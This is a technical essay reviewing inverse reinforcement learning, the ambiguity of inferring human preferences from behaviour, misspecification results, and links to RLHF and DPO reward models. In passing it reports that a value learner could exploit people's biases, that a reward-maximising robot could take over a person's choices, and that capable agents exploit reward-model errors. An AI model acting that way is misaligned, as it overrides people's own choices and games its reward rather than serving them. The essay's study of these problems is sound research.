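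These methods work well if mistakes are scattered around the right action, because more data then makes the right action easier to identify. But if someone regularly makes the same mistake, more data makes it look more like a preference. Suppose Sam wants to skip dessert but gives in 88% of the time. After three evenings on which Sam eats dessert, the learner from the first section, which considered only β = 2, assigns a 99.75% probability to the false conclusion that Sam prefers dessert. By the end of the month, that probability is practically 100%.

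The theorem doesn't have to contradict the survey's description of progress on reward ambiguity as a key milestone, because the survey's methods fix the planner in advance. The first step of Arora and Doshi's template models the expert as solving an MDP, which is an assumption about the planner. The learner then looks only for rewards that would lead this planner to the observed behaviour, and the methods have made real progress on choosing among those rewards. The theorem concerns a learner that doesn't know the planner. The progress the survey describes therefore helps find a person's real preferences only if the assumed planner is close to the person's own.

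Of the methods in the survey, Daniel Brown and colleagues' method of learning from ranked demonstrations comes closest to addressing the harder problem. It assumes that the ranking follows the true reward, rather than that the demonstrator acts well. That is often more believable, since a clumsy driver can usually tell a smooth merge from a rough one. But ranking is also behaviour, and someone with the opposite reward who put the worst attempts at the top would produce the same list. A ranker who consistently overrates fast driving would also pass that bias on to the learned reward. Reward models trained on people's comparisons of chatbot answers rest on a similar assumption.

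### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that value learning is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must share some assumptions about a person's reward or planner that no one could learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of them, plus enough data, would let a learner infer the rest.

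One idea is to examine the algorithm in the person's brain as well as their behaviour. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, judge from his confidence that he will win, and call to let him. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead to a call. Reading Alice's algorithm could show which one she has, because one version estimates the odds from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But a brain has no labels showing which parts of the algorithm are estimates, and even if it had, this method would work only if the labels were correct.

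Armstrong develops this point in the blog post *Learning human preferences*. "Black-box" knowledge covers all of an agent's behaviour, and "white-box" knowledge covers its whole algorithm. Neither tells us which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions, and Armstrong argues that observation can't settle this. Choosing the simplest labelling doesn't help much either, because it may call almost the whole brain an "action selector" and leave the preferences nearly empty, much like the indifferent planner. Armstrong suggests adding explicit assumptions, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, that red faces and shouting indicate anger, or that a particular behaviour shows a bias. A few of these might be enough for a learner to infer the rest of human psychology. In the pessimistic case, beliefs, preferences and biases are so entangled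 that even a long list of examples wouldn't separate them.

A bias can also be hard to tell from a preference in much simpler settings. In *Toy model of preference bias and extra information*, Armstrong imagines someone who values their favourite chocolate at €40 but is prone to anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a judgement towards it. Suppose this person bids €45 for the chocolate after hearing a high number and €35 after a low one. These bids fit someone who values it at €40 and has a bias of €5 in each direction. They also fit someone who has no bias and really enjoys chocolate more after hearing high numbers, although we find that explanation silly.

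Some researchers have built particular biases into the planner. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, infer a person's preferences together with how short-sighted the person is and whether they discount the future inconsistently. Such a learner can account for the possibility that Sam might regret the dessert, but only because its designers included that kind of regret in the model.

Others, including Rohin Shah and colleagues in 2019, have tried to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one such attempt as a promising start. It begins with a flexible planner set to noisy rationality, then adjusts the planner to fit an agent with systematic biases. The approach assumes that the true planner is close to noisy rationality, which excludes the Sam with β = −2. It also assumes that the learner gets supervised training in how planning works. That training requires cases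 where the reward is already known from something other than the behaviour the learner is trying to explain. The theorem still applies, but this kind of learning may need much weaker assumptions than a complete list of human biases.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. But a system that correctly identifies irrationalities also learns how to exploit people. Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a robot that only maximises a person's reward could have a reason to take over that person's choices. If the person isn't fully rational, the robot can achieve more reward by choosing for them, because the reward-and-planner model doesn't represent their interest in making their own choices.

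### How wrong can the model of the person be?

Any practical method will use a planner that is at least slightly wrong, as the near-Boltzmann planner was for Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft players. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. They consider a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under its assumed model. They ask whether this reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one and, as a stricter test, whether it must rank all policies in the same order.

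A learner that assumes perfect optimality isn't guaranteed to pass either test if the assumption is wrong in any way. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model finds the right optimal policies if and only if the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best ones most often. It gets the whole ranking right if and only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, with any positive β. Sam can therefore be erratic, and the learner will still work out what is best for Sam as long as Sam skips dessert more often than not. If Sam gives in more often than not, this is no longer guaranteed, and the Sam with β = −2 fails both conditions.

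None of the standard models is guaranteed to infer preferences correctly if it assumes the wrong discount factor. Skalse and Abate found this surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. Suppose a person values A at 10 and B at 15, but B arrives one step later and the person's discount factor is 0.5. B is then worth only 7.5 at the moment of choice, so the person usually takes A. A Boltzmann learner given the correct value for A but a discount factor of 0.9 would infer from the same choices that B is worth 7.5/0.9, or about 8.3. If a robot using this estimate could get either one for the person immediately, it would choose A, even though the person values B more.

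The 2022 results require the learned reward to be exactly equivalent to the true one, so they don't show whether a small mistake in the model causes only a small mistake in the reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the error and finds that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the learned reward. This is a more serious problem for value learning than the mirror-image agent, because we can dismiss the idea that people always do the opposite of what they want, but nobody can claim to have a model of human behaviour without small mistakes.

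*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers ambiguity and wrong models together. It partly supports the survey's optimism, because it finds that ambiguity is low under the Boltzmann and maximum causal entropy models as long as the learned reward is evaluated in the environment where the learner was trained. (Maximum causal entropy is a later version of Ziebart's entropy method.) But it also concludes that IRL in general can be highly sensitive to a wrong model of behaviour.

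The restriction to the training environment matters because Arora and Doshi, following Russell, count transfer to new environments among the main advantages of learning a reward. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that none of the standard models can guarantee this transfer when the transition probabilities change, even if the model of the person is perfect. Suppose braking on a dry road leads to a smooth stop or a small skid, each half the time. A driver who values both outcomes at 1 and a driver who values the stop at 2 and the skid at 0 both get an average of 1 from braking, so they behave identically. If rain raises the chance of a skid to 80%, braking is still worth 1 to the first driver but 0.4 to the second. A learner that has only seen recordings from the dry road can't tell which driver it has been watching.

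## What do alignment papers cite the survey for?

Judging by a handful of works, alignment researchers mostly cite the survey as a general pointer to inverse reinforcement learning. An alignment paper could also reasonably cite it for reward ambiguity or for poor transfer to new environments, which is one of the challenges Arora and Doshi discuss. These works are not a systematic sample, so they can't show how common each use is.

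*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) cites the survey, Ng and Russell (2000) and Abbeel and Ng (2004) when explaining that IRL algorithms try to determine a person's reward function. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) cites the survey and Ng and Russell in a sentence about related work. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long review of alignment research, cites the same two papers for the statement that IRL derives a reward function from observed behaviour. All three works discuss CIRL separately, and none uses the survey to support a claim about human values.

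### Where the details come from

These researchers need some of the results that the survey covers, but they cite other sources for them. For example, reward ambiguity is central to *Value Alignment Verification*. Brown and colleagues want a test that would tell a person whether a robot has the right values. They call a robot exactly aligned if its policy is optimal under the human's reward function. Because of reward ambiguity, the test can't just check whether the robot's reward function equals the human's. They cite Ng and Russell for this point.

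Their solution is to test only the comparisons that matter. Suppose the human's reward is a weighted sum of features, and the robot's is a sum of the same features with weights w. Let Φ(s,a) be the discounted feature totals that follow from taking action a in state s and then acting as the human would want. The robot passes if

w · (Φ(s,a) − Φ(s,b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is best for the human there, and every action b that isn't. In the left-or-right example, a human who values left at 1 and right at 0 would pass a robot that values them at 101 and 100. A robot that values both at 0 would fail, as it should, because it might do anything. (With "≥" instead of ">", it would pass.)

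Ambiguity does no harm here because the human doesn't need to find the robot's exact reward. Brown and colleagues show that if the human can design the test environments, two are enough to verify a rational robot across an infinite family of environments. But in the basic version of the test, the human has to know their own reward function, which is what value learning is supposed to find. The robot also has to be rational and answer questions about its rewards, values or preferences. If the human can only ask what the robot would do, exact verification is impossible.

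Liampas's paper tests what happens when new features appear after training has begun, so it could have cited the survey for a more specific limit, that inverse reinforcement learning depends on choosing the right features. The learner asks which of several candidate reward functions produces the best behaviour, and updates its estimate of the true reward from the answer. In grid worlds where some features appeared only in later batches, it reached optimal performance after about 40 updates, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. This is encouraging, but a program that knew the true reward answered the questions, and the designer had still listed every feature in advance, so the result doesn't solve the survey's problem of a feature that nobody thought of.

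Ji and colleagues say that identifying the reward function is still a challenge, and cite a 2021 paper by Kim and colleagues. Researchers usually credit a result to the people who proved it and cite a survey in place of a long list of references.

### Two works that use its contents

*A Survey of Foundational Methods in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an Alignment Forum post that began as a course project in 2022, cites Arora and Doshi for a list of challenges that includes measuring success, generalising to new states and the amount of computation required. On computation, the post adds that better algorithms can now handle much larger environments. This is more optimistic than the survey's criticism of methods that don't scale beyond a few dozen states, and a reader could easily mistake it for Arora and Doshi's view. The post then discusses safety without attributing anything further to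 them. It calls CIRL easily the most important version of IRL for value learning, and concludes that current IRL can't robustly handle rewards and environments as complex as value learning would require.

The most thorough use comes from outside alignment. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) adopts the survey's core challenges, its four families of methods and its grouping of later extensions, and quotes from it. This makes sense because the survey was written to help readers choose a method, and readers of this paper may want one for learning from recorded drivers.

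The survey also doesn't seem to be a standard reference in the value alignment literature. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023. They call the original CIRL paper influential and say the view that alignment means coordinating objective functions comes from it, but they don't cite Arora and Doshi. This is only weak evidence, because they selected papers that try to define value alignment and discuss its challenges, and Arora and Doshi's survey wouldn't qualify since it never mentions value alignment.

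### From ranked trajectories to reward models

The survey is still a good reference for what IRL is, where its main methods came from and why its answers are ambiguous. But it's a poor guide to how AI systems learn preferences now, because it barely covers the human comparisons that developers of language models rely on.

Timing explains part of the gap, because Arora and Doshi submitted their last revision in February 2021 and InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that extended reward models from summarising text to following instructions more broadly, came out in 2022. But the basic idea was older, since Paul Christiano and colleagues had trained simulated robots from human comparisons in 2017.

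The survey does include one close relative of these reward models: the 2019 method by Daniel Brown and colleagues that learns from ranked trajectories, known as T-REX. For each pair of trajectories, T-REX calculates the loss

−log [exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))]

where R₁ is the total reward that the neural network gives to the better trajectory and R₂ is the total for the worse one. The fraction is the probability that the better trajectory ranks higher, according to the network. If the totals are 3 and 1, this probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the network has them the wrong way round, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training changes the network to reduce the average loss, which pushes the two totals apart in the right direction.

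A reward model for a chatbot learns from pairs of answers to the same question. Ji and colleagues give its loss as

−log σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. This is the same formula. Dividing the top and bottom of the T-REX fraction by exp(R₁) gives 1/(1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), which is σ(R₁ − R₂). Both losses use the Bradley-Terry model, a model of paired comparisons from 1952. It's also the Boltzmann formula from Bayesian IRL with β = 1, except that the choice is between two whole trajectories or answers instead of two actions.

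The data differ, however. T-REX adds up a reward for each state along a demonstration, and someone or something has to produce the demonstrations first. A reward model typically gives one score to a finished answer, and the language model writes the answers itself, so people only have to choose between them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) consider this a major practical advantage. Asking users to write ideal answers is expensive and tiring, and people are often better at picking the better of two answers than at writing one.

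Sun and van der Schaar also argue that the Bradley-Terry loss isn't essential. To pick the best of several answers, a reward model only has to rank them correctly. A simple classifier that labels preferred answers as good and rejected ones as bad can do this too, and often works better when the human judgements are noisy.

### How IRL applies to language models

Writing text fits the problem the survey defines well. In Sun and van der Schaar's description, each action adds a token (a word or part of one) to the text so far, and only the reward is unknown. The learner knows exactly how each action will change the text, which removes one of the difficulties Arora and Doshi list. A reward model also has less need for hand-picked features, since it can use the representations a language model has already learned.

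Developers usually supply the reward through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train the language model to imitate good example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then train a reward model on human comparisons, and finally use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce answers that score highly. In this last stage, they usually subtract a penalty from the score if the language model makes an answer much more probable than it was after fine-tuning.

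The penalty is used because a learned reward is only an approximation, and training hard against it can raise the score while making the answers worse. Ji and colleagues cite evidence that more capable agents exploit errors in a reward more. So an error that hardly matters when a reward model ranks ordinary answers can become serious when a strong optimiser searches for high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the language model so that preferred answers become more probable relative to rejected ones, and the reward is implicit in those probabilities. According to Sun and van der Schaar, DPO is more stable and needs less tuning, but RLHF with an explicit reward model can beat it when developers tune the training carefully. An explicit reward model can also score several answers while the system is running and discard the bad ones.

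Whether any of this counts as IRL depends on the definition. Sun and van der Schaar classify T-REX, RLHF and DPO as preference-based reinforcement learning, separate from IRL, but they say RLHF and DPO can also be viewed as IRL methods because both infer what people want from feedback. This broader use of the term seems reasonable to me as a description of the goal, but it goes beyond the survey's definition, in which IRL starts from a policy or recorded trajectories.

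Supervised fine-tuning still uses demonstrations. It is a form of behaviour cloning, in which the model copies the expert's next action in each state. One mistake can take the model into a situation that the demonstrations don't cover, where it's likely to make more. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, the best possible bound on the expected number of mistakes over T steps grows with T²ε. If the learner can practise and the expert corrects its attempts, the bound grows only with Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, these terms are 10 and 0.1.

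IRL offers another way to use the same demonstrations. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the mathematics, frames IRL as maximising the probability of the expert's answers, as in supervised fine-tuning, while requiring the policy to be optimal for some reward model. This requirement can help only if the form of the reward function is restricted, because an unrestricted reward function could make almost any policy optimal.

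In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) introduce PARED, a method that restricts the explicit reward to a small set of features of the whole response. It trains a simple classifier to tell the expert's answers from the model's own, and uses the result as a reward. This improved the model's answers both when PARED chose among finished responses and when it guided further training. The gains appeared with and without a fine-tuning stage beforehand, so the demonstrations contained something useful that imitation alone had missed. PARED also let a single model adapt its responses to different audiences.

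PARED is much closer to the survey's methods than RLHF. Like the loop in Arora and Doshi's template, it compares the learner's behaviour with the expert's and looks for a reward that accounts for the difference. It also has the same ambiguity. If the expert's answers are shorter than the model's, the classifier may learn to reward brevity, whether the expert valued short answers or was just in a hurry.
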